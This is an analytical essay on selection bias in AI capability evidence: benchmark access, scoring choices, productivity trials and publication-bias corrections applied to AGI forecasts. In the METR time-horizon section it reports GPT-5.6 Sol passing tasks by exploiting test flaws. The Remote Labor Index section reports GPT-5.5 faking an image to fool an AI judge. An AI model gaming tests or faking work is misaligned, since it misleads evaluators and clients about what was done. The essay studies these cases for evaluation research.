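Evaluators also need money, and AI companies are among the few organisations with both the funds and an interest in the results. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used to score models, along with their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the other 20, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems the company has seen.

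In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once over two runs: five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (11%). An unfair advantage would produce the opposite pattern. The difference could easily be luck, but if access had doubled the model's success rate, there would have been only about a 2% chance of a result this favourable to the held-out problems.

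OpenAI claims that Astra scores 98% on the corrected version of Tier 4, which would mean it missed about one problem. If Epoch AI still withholds the same problems from OpenAI, Astra must have solved nearly all the withheld problems that remain after the correction, so its score can't come mainly from memorised answers to the problems OpenAI had.

A developer that studies 28 of the problems can learn what kinds of mathematics are useful on the test and train its model on similar material. Held-out problems do not detect this subtler advantage, because the training would help just as much on the other 20.

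Epoch AI fully owns a newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, but sells access to the programs that check answers. OpenAI was the only buyer when the collection launched in July 2026. A company with such a program can check any number of attempts in private and announce the one that passes. Epoch AI's own tests, which run a model four times on each problem, are better evidence of how often the model succeeds.

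First Proof also accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had systems in the third round. It spends the money on creating and grading problems, among other things, but did not use it to pay its editors in the second round. Since the referees graded anonymous solutions and First Proof publishes their reports, a donor would find it hard to buy a better score. But blind grading can't prevent a donor from benefiting if the organisers choose a kind of problem that suits its models.

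### When to trust a ranking

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks can rank models reliably even when the scores don't carry over to other tests. His main evidence comes from systems that identified objects in photographs. Models that did well on ImageNet, the standard test of the 2010s, also tended to do well on other tests. When researchers retrained the main models on ImageNot, a dataset they had made as different from ImageNet as possible, the ranking stayed the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* describes a related 2019 experiment in which researchers collected new photographs for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

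Hardt does not think we can assume the same stability for language models. ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, whereas language models learn from huge datasets that outsiders can't inspect. One model's training data may include far more material like the test than another's, so a worse model can score higher because it "crammed better for the test". He recommends giving every model the same practice material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that model rankings on two mathematics tests agreed much better after a procedure of this kind.

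He is also concerned about averaging many tasks into one ranking. He writes that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to changes that shouldn't matter. For example, adding weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the top models.

Recent studies support trusting large gaps between models' scores more than small ones. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) scored models on selected questions from five benchmarks. The overall rankings stayed much the same, but models with nearly equal scores could change places. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

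A reliable ranking would be enough for someone choosing between models, but it gives a forecaster too little information. Suppose three models, released a year apart, can complete tasks that take people one, two and four hours. Another three, released on the same schedule, can complete tasks that take one, ten and a hundred hours. Both sets have the same ranking, but they imply very different dates for AGI. To predict when AI will reach a given level, a forecaster has to know how far apart the models are and how far they are from that level.

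*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that most scores lack natural units, so a steeper line on a chart may reflect only how the test weights different kinds of progress. Hours of human work and dollars per solved problem are more meaningful units, but evaluators still have to decide how to count them.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even small decisions by an evaluator can change a score. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved 25% of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 with the usual output limit and 29% with a limit ten times as high, although the model had exceeded the usual limit on only 3% of the problems. In a later set of 32 runs, a bug set the model's reasoning to medium instead of high, as Epoch AI had intended. Epoch AI disclosed both details and said that OpenAI had supplied the credits for those runs.

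When METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to decide how to count cheating. The model sometimes got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task as intended. METR's post on the result gives an estimate of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

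The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. At METR's 131-day doubling time, this one decision makes a difference of about 20 months of progress.

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, cheats on six, and completes two of the other four. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if the evaluator excludes them, and 80% if the evaluator counts them as successes.

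Leaving out runs with suspected cheating introduces a selection effect of its own. If the model cheats mainly when it can't do a task, the remaining runs will make it look better than it is. Counting every suspect run as a failure could be too harsh, because the model might have completed some of those tasks if the shortcut had not been available. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get past the scoring program, which is a real ability but not the one METR set out to measure.

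The 71- and 270-hour estimates are also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. Lee reports that METR's David Rein had already called the measurement behind Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate "extremely noisy". A forecaster can use the 11 hours as a cautious estimate of what Sol did without cheating, but would need to check that METR treated cheating by earlier models the same way before adding any of the three figures to a trend line.

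### Evaluators inside the companies

Even with better tests, outsiders can't learn much about models that companies don't let them use. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who would work within AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

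The clearest example of such access so far is METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, an estimate no outside test could have provided, but its range is wide enough to include both a modest acceleration and a dramatic one. Access to internal data did not solve the problem of measuring work that has no clear score. It is not yet known whether OpenAI's pledge will lead to a comparable estimate.

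How much selection bias independent evaluations correct will depend on their terms. Evaluators who can see a company's records of failed attempts could report how many attempts it made for each success it announced, and those who can test models during development could shorten the delay before outsiders learn of new abilities. But if the company can choose which models evaluators see or veto what they publish, their findings will be selected in the same way as its own announcements.

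## What measurements of real work add

An evaluator inside an AI company may see the failed attempts, but most evaluators still measure how well a model does on a test. A *field measurement* records what changes in real work when people use AI, such as how long a job takes or how many products a team releases.

Field measurements avoid most of the filters described so far because they count all the work, including the failures. In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, or for which jobs, and the researchers then average the results over every job. A record of output, such as a company's log of changes to its code, also includes work that went badly.

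People choose whether to take part in a trial, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A trial takes months, so the models in it are old by the time anyone reads the results. AI can also raise a count, such as lines of code, without helping people get more done. Someone also decides whether to publish the results. Researchers can limit that choice by *pre-registering* a study, which means publicly filing their plan before they see the results.

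Registering a study afterwards doesn't protect against selective reporting as well as registering it in advance. Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled three experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that an AI code-completion tool raised the number of tasks they finished by 26%. The estimate may be sound, but the researchers registered the work after the fact, so readers can't use the registration to check which result they had planned to report.

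### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. On average, the 16 participants had five years' experience with their own open-source project, which had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

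Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each job. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested. They finished 246 jobs, which took about two hours each.

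Because the developers wrote their lists before the coin flips, AI couldn't affect which jobs counted. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or code submissions, which can go up because AI writes longer code or because people split one job into several. METR measured time instead:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

A negative value means that AI saved time.

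| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the developers down by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but they believed afterward that it had sped them up. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

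The recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project.

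Several of these causes would matter less for a newcomer or on a small new project, and the researchers warn against generalising from the trial. The 19% figure applies to experts using early-2025 tools. The gap between participants' beliefs and their measured times is still a reason for caution, because many claims about AI's usefulness still rest on what users say.

The forecasts also guarded against selective reporting. METR had described the trial to 88 outside experts and offered them money for accurate predictions, so it could hardly have withheld an unfavorable result without anyone noticing.

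### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) explained that randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI had distorted the sample this time. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours by hand.

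| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. For example, suppose AI saves developers 5% of their time on the tasks they submit and 90% on the one task in five that they hold back. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 22% of their time overall, but the trial measures only 5%.

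Some developers accepted tasks but didn't finish the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to spend the extra time doing tasks without AI.

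So this filter removes successes, the opposite of what happens when a company announces only its best results. It will get stronger as the tools improve, because working without them will become less attractive. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, or giving developers fixed tasks. It could also randomize by developer instead of by task. Developers would then hold back fewer tasks but have even more reason to refuse to take part.

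METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The enthusiasts' own estimates can't reliably measure it either, because the first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

METR has also compared automatic scoring with human standards on the same code. It had agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks from several of the projects in its first trial, without a developer's help. Becker and colleagues report, as a preliminary finding, that the agents often got the core function right but didn't meet all of the project's requirements. They typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of these attempts would pass an automatic check of whether the code works, but the project's maintainers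 would send them back.

The Remote Labor Index shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created the index. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Its main measure, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. Three people judge each project by majority vote, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement.

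The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers tuned the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four older models, which together had a 3.3% automation rate. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
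| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge put the models in nearly the right order but exaggerated how much better the new ones were. By its scores, Opus 4.8 was about six times as good as the older group, while people found it only two and a half times as good. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Anyone who opened the 3D model the picture supposedly showed could see that the model was crude, but the AI judge couldn't use the software well enough to check reliably.

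Even with human judges, scores have risen fast. The best model scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) gives the leading scores on 10 November as 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the rise to July came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety had switched to stronger harnesses and added a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The center allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 cost more to run. These are reasonable ways to find out what a model can do, but they make the rise from 2.5% a poor measure of how much the models alone improved.

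The organisers disclosed that one test run was incomplete. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of 240 projects, when its score was 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the score would still be 14.6% if the model failed the remaining 22.

The index falls between a test and a field measurement. Clients paid for the projects, but the AI gets a written brief and files and can't talk to a client. Welingelichte Kringen notes that the index also leaves out jobs that last for months, so the 41% figure for these projects doesn't apply to all remote work. The index does cover work that most benchmarks miss. Longer tasks are usually harder for models, but models did no worse on the projects that took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons from them.

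### Twice as much code

Few companies let outsiders study their records, but one software company did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 *pull requests* from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program's code, and merging it means accepting those changes. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

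The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Not all of that increase was due to AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% gain, which began with a jump of about 12% and grew with use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that builds over time.

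A company that rewards pull requests may get more of them without getting more work done, so the researchers checked for padding. The typical request had grown from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes had increased faster than the total. Both changes are evidence against padding, but they don't show that the extra code was valuable.

Quality held up on the crude measures available. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that *reverted* (undid) earlier changes stayed about the same. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The steady revert rate is less reassuring because people checked a smaller share of the changes for faults.

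The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. This is consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature projects. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it was keen on AI and did not limit spending, and they treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used a much broader sample, combining activity records for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with data on their AI use. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. But developers with AI started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases than those without it, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers also found moderately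 more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *C* be the amount of coding and *R* the remaining human work needed to release software, both equal to 1 before AI. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

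$$\text{releases} = \left(w\,C^{-3} + (1-w)\,R^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *w* is the weight of coding. If 2.8 times as much coding leads to 1.3 times as many releases, *w* is about 0.57. Unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 33%, so the coding tools would already have delivered nearly all they could. If *R* doubled too, releases would rise by about 130%. Coding and "the rest" only roughly match what the researchers measured, but the example shows how a large gain in one step can stay almost invisible until another step speeds up.

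### Novices in a laboratory and agents on a research project

Work in biology is physical as well as intellectual. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 with the safety filters off.

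Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells, 69% to 55%, but that difference could be due to chance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. In an analysis planned afterwards that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

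The trial was too small for such a hard assignment. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with chatbots and 12% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are stronger evidence that those chatbots didn't provide a very large benefit than that they provided none.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that beat experts on biology tests helped novices so little. The first is that the tests may not measure skills a beginner needs in the lab, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any chatbot. The second is that the novices may not have known how to get good answers, as about 40% never showed a chatbot a picture. But people who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, which counts somewhat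 against the second explanation.

AI research is the work that matters most to forecasts of rapid progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

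They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Most of the twelve collaborators surveyed before the runs expected the agents to fail, and their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. But they were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

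Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed all five of their runs, including two pilots. They contrast this with sending AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, where a developer can submit many and report only the ones accepted.

### Who took part, and which models they used

| Study | What it counts | Models or tools | Who took part | Safeguard against an unpublished result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
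| Becker and colleagues | Hours per job | Early 2025 | 16 developers; heavy AI users may have stayed away | Outside experts had already forecast the result |
| METR, second trial | Hours per job | Late 2025 | 57 developers willing to do some work without AI | None stated, but METR published data it considers unreliable |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | 2025 to April 2026 | One company that was keen on AI | The company took no part in the analysis or writing |
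| Demirer and colleagues | Commits, projects and releases | Three generations of coding tools | Developers who had chosen to use AI | None in the design: researchers can analyse existing records and not publish |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory tasks completed | Mid-2025 | 153 paid volunteers | Pre-registration, though an advisory board had to authorise publication |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Papers that experts would accept | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Authors of two unpublished papers | Disclosure of all five runs |
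| Remote Labor Index | Projects done to a professional standard | Up to Claude Fable 5.2 | Freelancers who supplied past projects | A public leaderboard |

The randomised trials have the strongest designs but tested the oldest models, so they provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026. The Remote Labor Index is up to date, but its tasks are less like ordinary work. The people most enthusiastic about AI didn't take part in METR's second trial, whereas such people ran the company in He and colleagues' study. Averaging the two results wouldn't remove either bias.

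Pre-registration doesn't rule out selective publication. The advisory board for Hong and colleagues' trial weighed the ethical risks of publishing, and two funders each had a seat on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. Nothing suggests that the board interfered, and the main result was not favorable to chatbots. But if the trial had found a large benefit, it might have been harder to publish, because the result could have been dangerous.

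AI companies also choose which of their own productivity figures to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's 81-page system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, doesn't mention this. The claim may be true, but readers don't know how many other projects Sol worked on, or whether it slowed any of them down. The estimate of weeks saved also depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's study were off by 39 percentage points when they made that kind of guess.

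### Do tests overstate ability, or does work lag behind it?

Test scores have risen much faster than most measures of finished work. The tests may overstate what AI can do because they measure only the parts of a job that a program can grade. Another possible explanation is that the ability is real, but people need time to learn the tools and companies need time to change how they review and release work.

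METR's agents, whose code worked but wasn't ready to merge, and the two rejected research papers support the first reading. The Remote Labor Index does too. Its judges assessed finished work and were under no pressure to adopt anything, so slow adoption can't explain why even the best model fell short on 59% of the projects.

The evidence for a lag comes mainly from software companies. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain kept growing for months after developers started using AI, and reviewers couldn't keep up. The shortage of reviewers may be less severe elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 points lower, but that gap disappeared when the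 analysis weighted by contributor. The rate was below 30% for a group of contributors that the paper calls "fleet operators", but it was already only about 50% before AI agents were in use.

The two readings also overlap. People review AI-written code because they don't trust it to be right, so a queue of unreviewed code is partly a sign of limited ability. If AI made fewer mistakes, companies could safely review less of its code.

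One way to tell the readings apart would be to track the same model's effect on work over a year. If work is lagging behind the model's ability, the model should become more useful as people learn to use it and companies reorganise. If the tests overstate its ability, its usefulness should soon level off. He and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because new models arrived while developers were still learning. When they tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, it looked as large as those of real releases.

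A quicker test would be to mix AI-written changes that pass all the automatic checks with changes written by people, and give both to experienced reviewers who have plenty of time and don't know who wrote which. Suppose the reviewers accept 80% of the human changes. If they accept nearly as high a share of the AI changes, the AI's code is good enough and something else is causing the delay. If they accept only 30% of the AI changes, the automatic checks were too easy.

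A company could also hire extra reviewers for half its teams, chosen at random. If those teams released much more software than the others without more faults, too little review capacity had been limiting how much of the AI's work could be used. If their reviewers mostly sent the extra code back for repair, the AI had not been able enough to produce much more usable code, and the shortage of reviewers had hidden this.

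## Working out a discount and applying it to an AGI forecast

Forecasters can rarely run such experiments themselves, so they have to combine existing press releases, test scores and field trials. Some of this evidence should move a forecast less than it first seems to. How much less depends on what the selection filter removed, which the forecaster has to estimate.

### Comparing reported results with the rest

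The best estimate of the discount comes from a complete record of results on the same tasks. In Aletheia's record, 13 of 700 attempts gave a correct answer to the intended problem, so a reader who assumed those 13 were typical would overestimate the success rate about 54-fold. Few announcements include such a record, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

One substitute is to compare benchmarks instead of attempts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* splits benchmarks by whether any leading developer has published a score on them, and estimates models' capabilities from each set. If developers trained for the tests they publish, or published only flattering scores, their models should look better on the published set. They did, by about two months' progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison could miss some inflation, because a single developer's score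 puts a benchmark in the published set even if every other developer left it out.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, only 10.3% of the possible scores. The reported scores are still useful. When Lin and Lin ranked models using all the eligible benchmarks instead of ten standard ones, the ranking's correlation with results on benchmarks they had set aside rose from 0.80 to 0.84. But developers had chosen to report those results too, so the test can't show how models would have done on benchmarks where their scores weren't reported.

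Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to estimate the filter with James Heckman's 1979 statistical model. The model has one equation for the score and another for whether anyone reports it, and it estimates how strongly the unexplained parts of the two are correlated. A reliable estimate requires an *instrument*, something that affects whether people report a score but not the score itself. A dataset's release date might work, since a paper can't report a score on a dataset released after it, whatever that score would have been.

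In simulations with strong selection, Howe's 90% intervals for the region with the scarcest data contained the true value 89% of the time with an instrument and 40% without one. Howe had no instrument for the real benchmark tables, which came from the website Papers with Code. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The other estimates differed in sign, with 0.87 for one pair of image tests and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe is an independent researcher working alone, but the difficulty is well known in economics and would affect anyone trying to infer developers' reporting rules from published scores alone.

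### Andrews and Kasy's correction

Economists have had more success with their own journals. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, start with all the studies in a field, published or not. Each study has a true effect ω and a result *z*, both measured in standard errors, and a result of *z* has a probability *p*(*z*) of being published. The distribution of published results is then

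$$f(z \mid \omega) = \frac{p(z)\,\varphi(z-\omega)}{E[p(Z^*) \mid \omega]}$$

where φ is the standard bell curve and *Z*\* stands for any result the study could have had. The denominator is the average chance of publication for a study with that true effect. This is the likelihood of a report under a known reporting rule, written for studies instead of coin flips. Only the relative chances of publication matter, because doubling every *p*(*z*) leaves the fraction unchanged.

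Suppose journals publish every result more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for significance, and a tenth of the rest. One way to correct a published result is to find the true effect for which half of published results would be higher than that result. This correction shrinks a result of 2.0 standard errors to about 0.7 and one of 2.5 to about 1.8, but hardly changes a result of 5. The right discount can therefore depend heavily on how far a result is beyond the threshold.

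Because *p*(*z*) is unknown, Andrews and Kasy estimate it in two ways, one of which uses replications. If an original study and its replication are equally precise and neither is selected for its result, a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. Any imbalance shows how results were selected. Using 18 replicated economics experiments, Andrews and Kasy estimate that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The replicators had picked each paper's most important significant finding, so the estimate also reflects their choice. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with 2 before.

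The other method needs no replications. Small, imprecise studies have to find large effects to reach significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. In research on minimum wages, this method suggests that studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. Correcting for this roughly halved the average effect. The two methods gave similar answers where Andrews and Kasy could use both, which is good evidence that they work.

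### Why AI evidence seldom qualifies

AI announcements rarely meet the conditions for either method. Many report a proof or a demonstration, with no standard error. Independent testers do rerun some benchmarks, as Epoch AI did with GPQA Diamond for eight models, but eight models are too few to estimate a reporting rule, and the reruns use the same questions as the original tests.

The precision-based method assumes that small studies don't measure systematically different effects from large ones. This assumption often fails for AI tests, because hard problems are expensive to write and mark, so the hardest tests are often the smallest. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures, while the much easier MMLU has 14,042 questions. A difference between scores on small and large tests may therefore be due to difficulty rather than selective reporting.

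Both methods also assume that, once the result is known, the decision to publish doesn't depend on the true effect. Andrews and Kasy point out that this assumption fails if a researcher runs two experiments and always reports the more significant one. It also fails for best-of-N reporting, because whether one attempt is published depends on the results of the others. Andrews and Kasy extend the replication method to cover such cases, but the extended method still needs systematic replications.

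How a result was improved also matters. *P-hacking* means repeating or adjusting an analysis until the result is good enough to publish. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes between rerunning the whole experiment and making small adjustments to the analysis. Cai and colleagues prove that fresh runs always worsen the bias in published estimates. Small adjustments worsen it if journals are only mildly selective but can reduce it if journals are very selective. This is probably because very selective journals otherwise publish mostly very lucky results, which exaggerate more than a near miss adjusted to just pass the threshold. They estimate that p-hacking may have reduced the bias by up to 54% in research on behavioural nudges and increased it by 27% in research on development aid. By analogy, rerunning a model until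 it succeeds should bias the evidence more than making small changes to the scoring.

Developers may also select results using information outsiders can't see, such as their own opinion of the model. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that some selection of this kind looks exactly like honest reporting in a field with larger true effects, so published results alone can't put an upper limit on the distortion it causes. A forecaster who finds no sign of selection in the published scores therefore hasn't shown that its effect is small.

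More disclosure would make the discount easier to work out. Andrews and Kasy explain that researchers can estimate the chance of publication under weaker assumptions if they know how many studies went unpublished. If they also have the unpublished results, they can check which results were published. OpenAI's count of the problems behind its October release helps, but outsiders would also need the list of failures.

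### How many attempts would ruin the claim?

If the filter can't be estimated, a forecaster can ask how strong it would have to be to make the report uninformative. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) do this for model rankings. They calculate how many versions a developer could have tried in secret before its model's lead over a rival stopped being statistically significant.

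The correction depends on how similar the versions are, because near-identical ones provide fewer opportunities for a high score by luck. Under a range of assumptions, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. This similarity is hard to measure even with complete data. For one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but 0.46 for the combined score that would determine the ranking. They also found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard weren't significant, even assuming no selection.

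The same approach works for a single success. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak system, the likelihood ratio of an announced success is 10 if there was one attempt, but it falls below 2 at 14 attempts and below 1.2 at 35. The forecaster then only has to judge whether 35 attempts are plausible. That many are plausible if each costs a few dollars, but much less plausible if each takes as much computing as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

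### A forecast with five reports

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain year, and then five AI companies each report an impressive result. If each report is twice as likely when AGI will arrive by then as when it won't, and the reports are independent, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2⁵ = 8, which is a probability of 89%.

A ratio of 2 is already a long way below 10, because a strong system today doesn't guarantee early AGI. Let *a* be the probability that the system is strong if AGI will arrive by the chosen year, and *b* the probability that it is strong if AGI won't. If the report is *L* times as likely from a strong system as from a weak one, its likelihood ratio for AGI is

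$$\frac{aL+(1-a)}{bL+(1-b)}$$

With *a* at 50% and *b* at 20%, a single pre-specified success (*L* = 10) gives a ratio of about 2. If the developer announced the success after up to 20 attempts, *L* is 1.6 and the ratio falls to about 1.2. Five reports at 1.2 each raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.2⁵ = 0.62, a probability of 38%.

Now suppose an independent evaluator publishes a good result on tasks fixed in advance, and the forecaster gives it the full ratio of 2. The forecast rises from 38% to 55%. This one result doubles the odds, while the five discounted reports together multiplied them by only 2.5.

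### Five reports, one cause

The calculation so far treats the five reports as independent, but they may have a common cause. Five companies might have adopted the same training method, or one company might have announced five results from one model. If the reports are only as informative as one or two independent ones, the forecast changes a great deal.

| The five reports count as | At face value (2 each) | Discounted (1.2 each) | Discounted, plus the independent result |
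|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 89% | 38% | 55% |
| Two | 50% | 26% | 42% |
| One | 33% | 23% | 38% |

Overcounting can distort a forecast as much as ignoring selection. A forecaster who takes all five reports at face value but recognises that they describe the same event reaches 33%, while one who discounts each report but counts all five separately reaches 38%.

If measurement errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports has a correlation of ρ, *n* reports are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five reports with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.7. The forecaster will usually have to guess ρ, but even a rough guess is better than setting it to zero by default.

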